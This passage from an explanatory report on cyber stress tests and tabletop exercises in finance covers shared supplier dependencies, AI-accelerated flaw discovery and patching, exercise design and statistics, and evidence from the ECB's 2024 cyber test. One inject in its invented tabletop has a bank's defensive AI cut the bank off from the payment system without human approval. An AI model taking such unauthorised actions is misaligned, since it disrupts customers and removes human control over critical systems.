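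The attack also affected the non-users, which weakens the comparison. If some of them sent fewer payments because they were short of cash, the gap between the groups would understate the damage. The bias is probably small, since non-users' payments fell only slightly, but it would be larger in a more serious attack.

Most of the difference between the 0.32% of payments disrupted in the real attack and the 38% in the simulation comes from which banks stopped paying. Even without workarounds, the real attack would have disrupted only 0.7% of all Fedwire payments on the first day, because the largest banks usually connect to Fedwire directly. The simulation stopped banks that send far more, and it gave them no other way to pay. A supervisor could run a scenario both with and without workarounds to see how much depends on them. The supervisor could also check whether staff are already authorised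 to use the manual route, which takes little effort and helped a great deal in the real attack.

### How a test can capture interaction

A dependency map is the simplest place to start. The supervisor asks each institution which suppliers and programs its essential services need, then asks the suppliers the same question. A small invented example shows why one round of questions is not enough:

| Bank | Payment software | Cloud provider behind the software | Recovery specialist |
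|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supplier 1 | Cloud X | Company R |
| B | Supplier 2 | Cloud X | Company R |
| C | Supplier 3 | Cloud Y | Company R |

A failure at Cloud X would stop both Banks A and B, and an attack on all three banks would leave them waiting for the same specialists. If the supervisor asked only about payment software, the three would appear independent. The map shows where joint failure could start, but not how likely it is or what the banks would do next.

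The supervisor can add some of the missing interaction by giving every participant common assumptions about the outside world, for example that Cloud X will be down for three days and that Company R can serve only one bank at a time. This prevents A, B and C from each assuming that they will be first in Company R's queue. It also makes their answers easier to add up than those in the Bank of England's 2022 test, where firms could adapt the scenario to their own business. But the supervisor has to guess how everyone will behave, and a wrong guess affects all the answers.

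A second round replaces some of those guesses with the participants' own decisions. The Bank of England already uses this method in its system-wide exploratory scenario. In June 2026, it sent participants in its current exercise on private markets a common scenario of a severe five-year global recession (Bank of England, *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, 2026). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system-wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025), the exercise has two rounds to account for interactions and amplification. In the Bank's earlier exercise, some firms had counted on borrowing from banks that turned out to be unwilling to lend them more, which neither side would have discovered by answering alone.

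The same method could work for a cyberattack. Suppose each of forty banks expects to receive £100 million by noon and plans to send £90 million. In the first round, thirty banks reply that they would stop all payments until they could check their data. The supervisor then tells the other ten to expect only about £25 million each and asks whether they would still send £90 million. If they say no, payments stop completely. A supervisor who ended the exercise after the first round would conclude that a quarter of the banks would keep paying.

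Two rounds may not be enough, because the ten banks' new answers could change what the other thirty want to do. Ideally the supervisor would keep running rounds until the answers stopped changing, but each round takes participants weeks or months, and people who have seen the first result may start giving the answers they think the supervisor wants.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, has encouraged authorities to pilot another approach, cyber resilience scenario testing. An authority chooses a vital function, such as payments, and estimates how much disruption the whole system could withstand. It then tests whether the institutions' combined response would keep disruption below that level. This approach is similar to the payments tolerance set by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. It avoids the common mistake of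 judging a sector by how many institutions meet their own targets. Even if 38 of 40 banks meet theirs, the other two might handle a third of all payments.

The Bank could combine these approaches if it chooses AI for its next system-wide exploratory scenario. Claims Journal reports that officials worry AI trading agents could respond to a shock in similar ways and so amplify it. Such correlated responses would leave very little time between one move and the next. A scenario about trading agents would need different participants from one about corrupted payment records, but both would need the second round.

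### What the supervisor may not know

Even a well-designed test can miss suppliers that supervisors don't know about. Financial supervisors can require a bank to list its suppliers, but they often have less power over the suppliers themselves, and least over a supplier's supplier. Eisenbach and colleagues had client lists only for significant suppliers. The UK has a regime for overseeing "critical third parties", the suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) also raises the question of how much resilience to expect from important technology companies that fall below that threshold. Smaller suppliers matter because they are one of the ways disruption reaches many firms at once in the middle one of the Bank's three scenarios for frontier AI.

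Shared software components are harder to spot than shared suppliers. Two banks may buy software from competing companies whose products contain the same free component, and neither bank may know it is there. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 suspected flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, whose code anyone can reuse. A supervisor would need to know which banks' systems contain code from each project, and few banks could provide that information quickly.

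Members of a group convened by the Bank of England warned that fast, autonomous AI systems with shared dependencies could fail together "even where the underlying AI models differ" (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). For example, a bank that buys its defensive AI from one company and its customer-service AI from another may still have connected both to the same database.

The Amazon outage started in Virginia and reached customers in Britain, but no British supervisor could have inspected the data centre that failed. The payment studies cover only the United States, so they can't show how a shortage in New York would reach London. The designers of a national test can assume that a foreign supplier or bank has failed, but they have to guess how long the recovery will take and whether foreign clients will get help first. Supervisors could reduce the guesswork by giving the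 same scenario to institutions in several countries, if they were willing to share the results.

Because so much supplier data is missing, a supervisor shouldn't treat a dependency map that shows no links between institutions as proof that they are independent. The supervisor could invent a hidden link for the exercise by telling participants that a component used by half of them has failed, without saying which half. The supervisor would then ask each institution how long it would take to find out whether it was affected. The answers would be useful even if the supervisor had no supplier data.

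### Whether AI makes joint failure more likely

Andrew Bailey called for more severe scenarios in an August 2026 letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He singled out "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as quoted in The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, and linked the danger to the financial system's reliance on a small number of suppliers. The Financial Stability Board's summary of the letter, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), adds that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine market-wide confidence.

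Attackers can use AI to find a flaw in a widely used program once and then exploit it at every institution that runs the program, which makes simultaneous failures more likely. But the program's maker can also use AI to find the flaw first, and a single repair can protect everyone who installs it. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks, whose products protect many other organisations, disclosed 26 vulnerabilities in its May 2026 update instead of the usual handful, and said that AI had found most of the underlying issues.

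The table below uses the forty-bank example to show how the two effects combine. In the first case, AI doubles the yearly chance of a shared event. In the second, it speeds up repairs so that the event hits a quarter of the banks instead of half. In the third, it does both. The chance of an outage from other causes stays the same.

| Effect of AI | Chance of a shared event | Share of banks hit | Ten or more fail | Twenty or more fail |
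|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Half | Once in 25 years | Once in 39 years |
| More shared flaws exploited | 8% | Half | Once in 12.5 years | Once in 20 years |
| Faster repair | 4% | A quarter | Once in 36 years | Once in 13,000 years |
| Both | 8% | A quarter | Once in 18 years | Once in 6,600 years |

If AI has both effects, failures of ten or more banks become more frequent, but failures of twenty or more almost disappear. Each bank's chance of an outage stays at 5%, so individual tests would again show no change. Faster repair would also shorten the queue. With about eleven banks down instead of about twenty-one, the specialist company could restore them all in four days instead of six.

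The very low figures for twenty banks depend on the optimistic assumption that whether one bank patches in time is independent of whether the others do. If all forty have to wait for the same supplier to write the patch, they will tend to be safe or exposed together. Suppose the supplier finishes in time for half of the shared events. An 8% chance of a shared event then becomes a 4% chance of one that gets through and hits half the banks, as in the first row. The faster patching would only have offset the increase in attacks.

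Over the next few years, AI will probably increase the risk that many institutions fail at once in sectors that patch slowly. An attacker needs to find a shared flaw only once, but each bank or power company has to test the fix on its own systems. Institutions may also come to depend on the same few AI companies for their defences. In November the Bank of England wrote that AI developments were already deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. The main evidence against an increased risk is that attacks have not yet risen as sharply as the number of discovered flaws. Defenders may be keeping up, or attackers may not yet have made much use of the new flaws.

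Automatic updates would close much of the gap in speed, but the faulty CrowdStrike update reached millions of machines in 78 minutes because customers didn't have to approve it. Suppliers can limit the damage by sending an update to a small share of customers first, but this leaves everyone else exposed to the original flaw for longer. A test could present institutions with both risks by running the scenario twice, once with criminals exploiting a shared flaw before the patch arrives and once with the rushed patch taking the same institutions offline.

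## What tabletop and sector-wide exercises can measure

A bank can estimate on its own how long a bad patch would keep it offline. But it needs to work through the scenario with its regulator and the software's maker to find out whether the regulator would press it to install the patch while the maker advised it to wait.

The FCA and the UK's Ministry of Defence ran an exercise with about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence. The scenario in the FCA's *Defence, Security, and Resilience Lab* combined false satellite navigation signals, damage to several subsea cables and a cyberattack on a station where cables come ashore. YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026) reports a 1 December speech in which the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that many firms' plans, which they had made separately, failed during the exercise. Firms understood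 their own weaknesses but were less confident about those they shared with competitors. The FCA now asks them, for example, whether a backup would still work if every other firm switched to the same provider at once.

### How organisers build an exercise

Organisers start with objectives, which should be narrow enough for an observer to say afterwards whether the players met them. For example, "agree within an hour which authority will speak to the public" is specific enough, unlike "improve coordination".

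The players should be the people who would make the decisions in a real incident. A deputy may know the plan better than the chief executive but lack the authority to shut down a payment system. The control team must play everyone who is absent, such as a supplier, a journalist or a foreign regulator. It also controls the timing and decides what happens when a player acts.

The control team works from a list of injects, the new pieces of information that move the story along. Each entry gives the time, the recipient, the channel (such as a phone call or a news report) and the response the designers expect. A good list has spare injects in case the players solve a problem early or ignore it.

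Observers record who decided what, when, and on what information, but they shouldn't help the players. The players then hold a debrief to discuss what happened, preferably on the same day, before they start to remember their decisions as better than they were. The organisers write an after-action report that compares the observers' notes with the objectives and gives each weakness an owner and a deadline.

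In a very large exercise, a central team can't write everything. For GridEx, a North American exercise on attacks against the electricity grid, the central team prepares a common scenario and materials, which planners at each organisation use to design their own local version (Security Management, *Mass Emergency Planning Exercise Tests Resilience to Coordinated Converged Attacks*, 2024).

### Two suppliers attacked on the same morning

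The following invented tabletop exercise has three banks, a payment system operator, a central bank, a conduct regulator, a finance ministry and a cyber agency. Supplier P makes the banks' payment software, and Supplier L runs the service their staff use to log in. Criminals have used an AI model to find a flaw in each supplier's product, but the players don't know this at the start.

| Time | Inject | Decision it is meant to expose |
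|---|---|---|
| 7.30 a.m. | All three banks see duplicate payments. Supplier P tells each of them that it has a software fault. | Whose job is it to notice that three reports may be one incident? |
| 8.10 a.m. | Supplier L warns that an intruder may have copied staff passwords. | Does anyone who hears from L also know about P? |
| 8.40 a.m. | The cyber agency receives secret intelligence that one group is attacking both suppliers with AI. | Who can approve its release to bank staff without security clearance? |
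| 9.15 a.m. | P offers an untested patch. L asks clients to change nothing until it has copied the evidence. | Who decides when two suppliers give conflicting instructions? |
| 9.30 a.m. | One bank's defensive AI disconnects it from the payment system without human approval. | Who can reconnect it, and what proof will the others want? |
| 10.15 a.m. | Email fails at two authorities. A false news report says that customers have lost their savings. | Who speaks for the sector, and how do they reach one another? |
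| 11 a.m. | The only available recovery company can help P or L today, but not both. | Does any authority have the power to set the order? |
| 1 p.m. | The operator must know by 2 p.m. whether to keep the payment system open past 6 p.m. | Who decides, and do they know how many payments are waiting? |

Microsoft's email and messaging services failed at about 6 p.m. on 12 November 2026 and stayed down into the next day, so the email failure in the scenario is realistic, even if it may look contrived.

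The players need to know about AI only at 8.40 and 9.30, but AI also affects the timetable. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) lists a "collapse of defensive time buffers" among the effects of frontier AI on cyber risk. The organisers could test whether the lost time matters by giving a second group the same injects with half the time between them. If only the second group mishandles the conflicting instructions at 9.15, the likely problem is too little time. If both groups do, the problem may be that nobody has the authority to decide, which a quicker procedure won't fix.

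### What observers can see, and what they have to take on trust

An exercise gives direct evidence about decisions. Observers can record who makes each decision, if anyone does, how long it takes, and what information players asked for but couldn't get. They can also find conflicts between legal powers, such as when one authority wants a bank to share customer data that a rule requires the bank to protect.

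GridEx VIII, in November 2025, exposed a legal problem. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces a recommendation from the exercise that the US and Canadian governments work with industry to identify technology that companies can legally use against drones. Testing whether a device stops a drone would not show whether a power company is allowed to use it.

Decision times in an exercise can differ from those in a real incident. If all the players are already at a table at 9 a.m., the exercise leaves out the time it would take to find them at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Organisers could measure that separately, and cheaply, by calling the decision-makers one night without warning and recording who answers. Many exercises also compress time. If a six-hour scenario is run in two hours, a 20-minute argument takes up an hour of scenario time, though it might take 20 minutes in a real incident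 too. Observers should therefore record both the actual time and the scenario time.

An exercise can't show whether backups could be restored or defences would hold. If an engineer announces at 11 a.m. that the bank will have clean records by 2 p.m., the control team can accept the claim, reject it or roll a die to decide, but none of these tests the backup. If a tabletop ends with every service running again, that mostly reflects how the exercise was scripted.

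The players also know that the money isn't real. A chief executive who stops all payments in an exercise might hesitate in a real attack if thousands of people would miss their wages. Other people might be more cautious in an exercise because colleagues and regulators are watching them.

### One run is one sample

Suppose that in 30% of runs of a scenario, the banks would all cut their links to one another and bring payments to a halt. A single exercise would then have a 70% chance of missing the problem:

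chance of missing it = (1 − 0.3)ⁿ, where n is the number of independent runs

If a failure occurs in 30% of runs, three runs would miss it 34% of the time, and it would take nine to bring that figure below 5%. Most sectors run a big exercise once every year or two, so a good result is weak evidence that the sector would make the same choice again. A bad result is more informative because it shows that the failure can happen under the conditions of the exercise.

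Adding players to an exercise doesn't necessarily add separate tests. Around 5,000 experts took part in Cyber Europe 2026, an exercise on 10 and 11 June about attacks on rail and maritime networks, according to Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks*. They don't count as 5,000 separate tests, because they were responding to the same crisis and one group's decisions can affect what the others face. GridEx comes closer to many parallel tests, because each organisation plays its own version of the scenario. The local changes make the scenario more realistic for each organisation but the results harder to compare.

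Military wargamers have argued about these problems for much longer than bank supervisors. In *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), Peter Perla treats players' ability to change what happens next as essential to a wargame. Many tabletops don't allow this, because scripted events arrive on schedule whatever the players do. A fixed script makes two runs easier to compare, but it can't show the consequences of a bad decision. If the control team changes the story in response to the players, the exercise is more realistic, but its result depends partly on the team's judgement. Stephen Downes-Martin argued in *Adjudication* (2013) that umpires can in effect become the most important players.

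The best-known example is Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired general commanding the enemy side, sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The controllers refloated the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do next because thousands of troops were still waiting to take part. After that, the exercise could no longer show how the fleet would do against such an enemy. A control team in a financial exercise faces a similar temptation to override the players if the banks stop all payments at 10 a.m. and 200 people have set aside the whole day.

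The results also depend on who takes part. A bank will naturally send its best crisis manager, who may be away during a real attack. One remedy is to run the scenario again with deputies.

Observers can disagree about what they saw. Suppose two of them each judge 20 decisions as timely or late and agree on 16. That sounds good, but if each called 80% of the decisions timely, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

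kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A kappa of 0.38 is low enough that the organisers should define "timely" more clearly before they report that the sector made 80% of its decisions on time.

Repeated runs can turn an exercise into something like an experiment. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players, varied what teams knew about cyber weaknesses in nuclear command systems, and compared their choices. A financial supervisor couldn't recruit that many chief executives, but it could run a two-hour version of its own exercise with a dozen groups of middle managers, then bring in senior executives only for the decisions on which the groups had split.

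### What recent exercises tested and found

The G7 countries' financial authorities held an exercise on 18 May 2026 that simulated a large-scale cyberattack across all seven countries, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. The players came from finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities, and the exercise tested improvements identified in earlier simulations. The Treasury called it a success and announced a strategy for more frequent exercises but gave no findings, so outsiders can't tell what the players decided or how long they took. The Banque de France reported that the previous exercise, in 2024, included private firms as well as 23 authorities, but the Treasury names only authorities for 2026. If no firms took part, the control team had to invent the banks' reactions, and the exercise could test coordination between governments but not whether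 banks would follow their lead.

The G7's plan for AI tabletop exercises is less definite than some headlines suggested. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026), citing Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, reports that ministers and central bank governors decided on the exercises at a meeting in Bangkok. The official communiqué said only that they had discussed frontier AI's effect on cyber risk and ways to strengthen "collective preparedness", which Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* treated as partial confirmation. Officials had not announced a date by 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The exercises would test how well authorities detect threats, share information and coordinate. Private firms might join, depending on the scenario (InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової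 системи від кібератак* (2026)). Including private firms would be worthwhile because banks would see the first signs of most attacks.

Also in October, the UK financial sector ran SIMEX26, a simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider. The Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance jointly chair, organised it. No findings were public by early December, but a real outage may help to interpret them. *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026) reports that a power failure in Google Cloud's London region disrupted several banks on 20 October, and that customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among those reporting problems. The organisers could compare how quickly firms and authorities contacted one another that day and in the simulation, a check that few exercises get within weeks.

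The Bank of England planned an AI exercise for financial authorities in December, but no results had appeared by the 5th of that month. An exercise for authorities is suited to questions about legal powers and who leads, such as those at 8.40 and 11 a.m. in the invented tabletop. Unless banks also take part, it can't show whether forty banks would wait for the authorities to agree before cutting their links.

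GridEx VIII has the fullest public record of the recent exercises. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023 (American Public Power Association, 2025), which shows growing interest in the exercise but doesn't measure readiness. Participants played locally on 18 and 19 November, and a tabletop followed on the 20th. Developments Today's *War-Gaming the Grid's Worst Day* describes the scenario, in which a hostile state attacks the grid during a heat wave and an international sporting event, with drones, gunfire and vandalism at the same time. Besides the advice on drones, the organisers recommended better communication between the grid's reliability coordinators and the council of electricity executives that works with government in an emergency. They also wanted military bases and power companies to agree on how much reliable electricity the bases need. These findings concern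 people and their powers, as one would expect from an exercise, and they would also apply to an AI-enabled attack.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a tabletop exercise on AI incidents in June 2024 with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, and another that September focused on financial services. They dealt mainly with incidents affecting AI systems and how organisations should share information about them. In January 2025 CISA published an AI cybersecurity playbook that drew on both exercises, with checklists of what a company should report and how the agency would use it. The government's AI Action Plan that July called for a dedicated centre for sharing information about AI threats. CISA ran its tabletops nearly two years before a model first completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small company, so they are a poor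 guide to how authorities would cope with attackers who have such models.

### Why organisers publish so little

| Exercise | Held | Public findings by 5 December 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK finance, cyberattack | 9 November 2018 | 27 September 2019 | 10½ months |
| Clearing houses, failure of a shared member | November 2025 | 19 June 2026 | About 7 months |
| GridEx VIII | 18–20 November 2025 | 2 March 2026 | 3½ months |
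| G7 cross-border exercise | 18 May 2026 | None | – |
| SIMEX26 | October 2026 | None | – |

If SIMEX26's findings took as long to publish as those of the 2018 exercise, they would appear around September 2027. By then, the designers of the Bank's AI stress test would probably have finished its scenario. They may have access to the unpublished results, but a hospital or a foreign bank planning its own exercise won't.

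Organisers have good reasons to be cautious about publishing results. If a report revealed that the authorities couldn't reach one another between midnight and 6 a.m., criminals would know when to attack. A bank executive is also more likely to admit that a plan failed if the admission won't appear in a newspaper. The FCA and the Ministry of Defence held their exercise under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

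But secrecy also keeps others from learning from an institution's mistakes, and keeps outsiders from checking whether the same mistakes recur two years later. Rathi's remark that many plans fell apart is alarming, but a bank that wasn't there can do little with it without knowing how many failed or at which inject.

Some organisers publish some of what they learn. After the exercise in which 38 clearing houses practised for the failure of a shared member, the Bank of England published participants' feedback and recommendations (Regulation Tomorrow (2026)). The GridEx VIII report includes the scenario, participation figures and planned changes to the next exercise (American Public Power Association). An early UK exercise, Waking Shark 2, brought together 220 people from 20 institutions for a day. Its public report reached a conclusion that was useful to every bank but of little use to an attacker,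 that one organisation should oversee the banking sector's communications in an attack (ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response*).

Organisers of most exercises could probably publish much more than they do. They could withhold firms' names, the technical route of the attack and any unfixed weakness, and still report how long each major decision took, which information was missing and which powers conflicted. Delaying publication by a few months would give institutions time to fix the most dangerous gaps first. Advanced AI models can help criminals find software flaws whether or not a supervisor publishes a report, so keeping general technical weaknesses secret will protect institutions less than it used to. But a gap in midnight staffing, which only insiders know about, should stay secret until it is fixed.

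### Giving an exercise the results of a stress test

A stress test can supply the technical facts that an exercise can't produce. The supervisor first asks each institution how long it would take to repair its systems, then gives those times to the control team, which treats them as facts in the exercise. The players can no longer escape a hard decision by announcing a quick recovery. The two results then fit together:

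time until service returns = time to decide + technical recovery + time to reconnect

Suppose a payment system fails at 7 a.m. and all payments are due by 6 p.m. In the stress test, the operator reports that technical recovery takes eight hours. In the exercise, executives take two and a half hours to authorise a shutdown and rebuild, and other firms take another hour and a half to agree that reconnecting is safe. The total is 12 hours, so the service returns at 7 p.m., an hour late. The stress test alone would have suggested that the operator could meet the deadline, because it left out the four hours of decisions. The exercise still needs the stress test for a reliable estimate of the repair time. In the next stress test, the supervisor can ask the operator to allow for the extra four hours.

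The Bank of England's current stress test and SIMEX26 aren't in the ideal order for this purpose. The stress test was still running in October, so the simulation could have used early answers at best. The 2027 AI stress test could fit better. The last two simulations were two years apart. If that gap holds, the next one would be in autumn 2028, when the Bank might have recovery times from the 2027 test to give to the players.

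A supervisor can also add injects to the stress test itself. CyberCube describes how participants in the 2026 test of British insurers received new information in stages. This makes it harder to prepare one polished answer in advance, but an insurer working through the stages alone still can't see what its competitors are about to do.

Chaining the two methods can also carry errors from one to the other. If the eight-hour estimate is too optimistic, the players will act with too little urgency, and everyone may come away trusting the estimate more because an exercise used it. The control team should therefore know whether each recovery time comes from a real restoration, like the ones the European Central Bank required of 28 banks in 2024, or from an engineer's guess. If it is a guess, the team could prepare two versions of the afternoon, one with an eight-hour repair and one with a 16-hour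 repair, and choose between them only after the players have committed to a plan.

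## Whether tests and exercises change what institutions do

A bank that discovers in a test that its repairs take too long is no safer until it shortens them. Evidence that a test or exercise made a difference comes in five forms, which make up a ladder from weakest to strongest:

- **Learning.** Participants say they learned something, such as how their own slow repair would affect other banks.
- **Plans.** The bank rewrites its recovery plan, or a regulator rewrites a rule.
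- **Action.** The bank spends money or changes its systems, perhaps by adding a protected offline backup.
- **Performance.** In a later test, the bank restores its payment records faster than before.
- **Harm.** A real attack does less damage than it would otherwise have done.

Lessons can get lost at any of the four steps from learning to reduced harm. If 70% of lessons got through each step, only about 24% would lead to reduced harm (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

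The ladder ranks what a study measures, but a study also needs a good comparison. A careful comparison of spending at tested and untested banks can be more convincing than a story about one bank that coped well with an attack.

### What capital stress tests did to lending

The most careful research concerns capital stress tests. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) compared American banks that regulators had tested with banks they had not. The tested banks reduced their supply of credit, especially to riskier borrowers. This is evidence that the tests changed what banks did, although the comparison is imperfect because regulators had chosen the largest banks, only 19 of them in the first test in 2009.

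That result may not carry over to cyber tests. Risky loans lose the most in a capital test's scenario, and a bank that does badly may have to raise capital or cut its dividends, so it has a direct financial reason to make fewer of those loans. Cyber tests usually set no capital requirement. Lending is also easier to change than resilience, because a bank can turn down a risky borrower immediately but may need years to replace an old payment system.

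In *The Disciplining Effect of Supervisory Scrutiny in the EU-Wide Stress Test*, Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023) examined another possible cause, supervisors' scrutiny of banks. In the 2016 test, supervisors questioned banks about their figures and sent some figures back for correction. Banks that took part later reduced their credit risk compared with banks that did not, and the reduction was larger where the questioning had been more intensive. The effect could carry over to cyber stress tests, because supervisors can question a bank about its backups as closely as about its loans.

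### Spending after the European Central Bank's cyber test

Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplining digital risk*, studied whether scrutiny had the same effect in the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test. They start from a reason why banks might spend too little on security. In their model, every bank benefits when any bank becomes more secure, but each pays only for its own security:

bank's payoff = b × (all banks' investment) − (its own investment)² ÷ 2θ

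Here b is what each bank gains from one unit of security anywhere in the system, and θ is higher for banks that can provide security cheaply. A bank that considers only its own payoff invests bθ. With N banks, the amount that would be best for the whole system is N times as much. The model exaggerates the gap by assuming that every bank benefits equally from everyone's security, but banks probably do invest less than is best for the system.

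A supervisor can narrow the gap by setting a benchmark and making it unpleasant to fall short. In the model, banks below the benchmark raise their investment exactly to it, and banks already above it change nothing. A test should therefore affect mainly the banks that had been spending too little. The researchers checked this in four steps:

1. They took 96 banks' annual spending on IT security from a confidential ECB questionnaire covering 2019 to 2024. They left out 2022 because banks were filling in that year's form around 9 March 2023, when the ECB first announced the test.
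2. They estimated what each bank would be expected to spend before the announcement, given its finances, technology, staffing and past attacks.
3. They ranked banks by how far their spending in 2020 and 2021 fell short of the estimate, and classed the lower half as "laggards".
4. They compared the change in laggards' spending after the announcement with the change at other banks.

The averages show laggards almost catching up. In this table, 100 is the other banks' average before the announcement.

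| | 2019–2021 | 2023–2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggards | 53 | 105 | +100% |
| Other banks | 100 | 115 | +15% |

After adjusting for other differences between banks, Abidi and colleagues estimate that laggards increased their spending by 81% relative to the others, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 200%. Spending across all the banks rose by about 45%, but that figure has no comparison group, and some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

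The ECB tested every bank in the study, so even the 81% compares two groups of tested banks. Something other than the test could have pushed laggards to spend more at the same time. The researchers write that they know of no institutional mechanism likely to have done so, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) looks like one. The EU adopted this law on financial firms' technology risks in December 2022, three months before the ECB announced its test, and the law has applied since January 2025. Banks with weak security presumably had to do the most to comply.

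The method for identifying laggards may also exaggerate the effect. It adjusts for each bank's usual spending, so a bank could count as a laggard because its spending dipped in 2020 and 2021. Temporary dips tend to reverse with or without a stress test. The biggest dips would produce the biggest rebounds, and the response was concentrated among the most extreme laggards. However, the two groups' spending trends did not differ significantly before 2023, although three years is a short period for detecting a difference.

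The evidence that scrutiny caused the increase is weaker than the evidence that spending rose. Among banks that received the most supervisory attention, laggards increased their spending by 90% relative to their peers, compared with 21% among the remaining banks. That gap is consistent with scrutiny causing the increase, but both estimates are so uncertain that it could be chance. When the researchers divided the banks by the severity of supervisors' findings alone, the figures were 96% and 80%. The extra spending also began in 2023, before supervisors issued those findings in 2024, so banks must at first have been reacting to the prospect of scrutiny or to something else.

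Kok and colleagues compared tested banks with untested ones, but the test they studied could affect banks' capital requirements and reputations. Abidi and colleagues studied a test that had no direct capital consequences and no published results for individual banks, but they had no untested group. Supervisors also used that test's findings in the annual review that sets each bank's requirements, so it could still influence capital indirectly. Together the two studies make it fairly likely that scrutiny changes what banks do, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

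### More spending, slower recovery

Between the two periods, banks' average losses from successful attacks fell by 55% and the average time to detect an attack fell by 6%. But the average time to recover rose by 48%, even though the ECB had tested recovery.

Recovery times rose by 42% at laggards and by 56% at other banks, a difference that could easily be chance. Abidi and colleagues suggest that recovery took longer because attacks had become more sophisticated. Banks may also have started to measure recovery more honestly, for example by counting the hours spent checking data after the machines restarted. Neither explanation is evidence that the test slowed recovery, but there is no sign that the test sped it up.

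Relative to other banks, laggards did report about half as many significant attacks as before. This could be a real reduction in harm, or laggards could have changed what they counted as significant. The number of critical systems past the end of their supported life fell by about a third across all banks, but it did not clearly fall more at laggards than at the rest, which gives little support to the first explanation.

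Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues suggest in a shorter article, *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, that similar tests might work for energy grids and telecoms, but they call this an open question. A power company whose regulator has no equivalent of the ECB's annual review might respond less to a test than a bank would.

### Knowledge and confidence after an exercise

Most research on exercises comes from health emergencies, and much of it concerns learning. *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, a 2017 literature review by Skryabina and colleagues, found that exercises could improve participants' knowledge and confidence and reveal gaps in plans. Much of the evidence came from participants' own assessments.

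Knowledge, confidence and performance do not always rise and fall together. A hospital manager may answer every question about the evacuation plan correctly and still take 40 minutes to find the person who can authorise it. An exercise that goes badly may do more good than one that goes smoothly, because people learn what to fix, but it may also leave them less confident, and it would score worse on an exit questionnaire.

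Skryabina and colleagues later studied health staff who responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Staff who had taken part in an exercise beforehand tended to say they felt better prepared. The study looked at a real emergency, but it still measured how staff felt rather than how patients fared. People who join exercises may also be more experienced than those who don't.

The public inquiry into the bombing found that earlier exercises had shown a single police duty officer could be overwhelmed in such an attack, but the lesson was lost and this happened on the night. Exercise Cygnus, which rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, produced 22 detailed lessons for the UK government. By June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had fully dealt with fewer than half of them.

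American banks offer a more encouraging case. After the Hamilton Series, a set of joint exercises between the financial industry and the government, the industry launched Sheltered Harbor in 2015. Participating institutions store a protected copy of customers' account records every night, away from their main networks, which they did not do before. The exercises may not have been the only cause, however, because a destructive attack on Sony Pictures in late 2014 had also given bank executives good reason to worry about backups.

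### New rules and old findings

The UK's cyber stress tests changed some of the rules for firms. After the 2022 test, the Financial Policy Committee added the exceptions to its payments tolerance in March 2023. After the 2024 test, the FCA clarified that giving priority to critical payments was unlikely to break its rules on treating customers fairly. Both are changes to plans, and their link to the tests is unusually clear because each addressed a problem that a test had revealed.

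Neither change shows that firms behaved differently afterwards. Mackinnon and Benjamin found that most participants in the 2024 test still lacked a mature understanding of the payments tolerance, more than a year after the committee had revised it. They also reported that the industry was already building the test's lessons into its own tolerances and instructions for handling incidents. The next test could easily check this by asking each firm to list, within an hour, the payments it would make first.

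The ECB can follow up more directly through its annual review of each bank. It planned to use the test's results in that review in 2024, according to MFSA's *ECB concludes cyber resilience stress test* (2024). In the results of the next year's review, the ECB (2025) told banks to "step up their efforts" to fix the weaknesses supervisors had identified.

Some findings were still open in July 2026, two years after the test. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to the chief executives of ECB-supervised banks, Buch (2026) asked them to deal with these findings "without delay". The letter doesn't give the number of open findings, so readers can't judge how well the follow-up worked. Publishing the share of findings closed after one and two years would help them judge this without revealing any bank's weaknesses.

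The deficiencies that Walker reports at most banks in the 2026 review also don't settle whether the stress test changed what banks do. Supervisors may have looked harder or raised their standards since the test, so they could have found more weaknesses even if security had improved.

### Why the same weaknesses keep appearing in live tests

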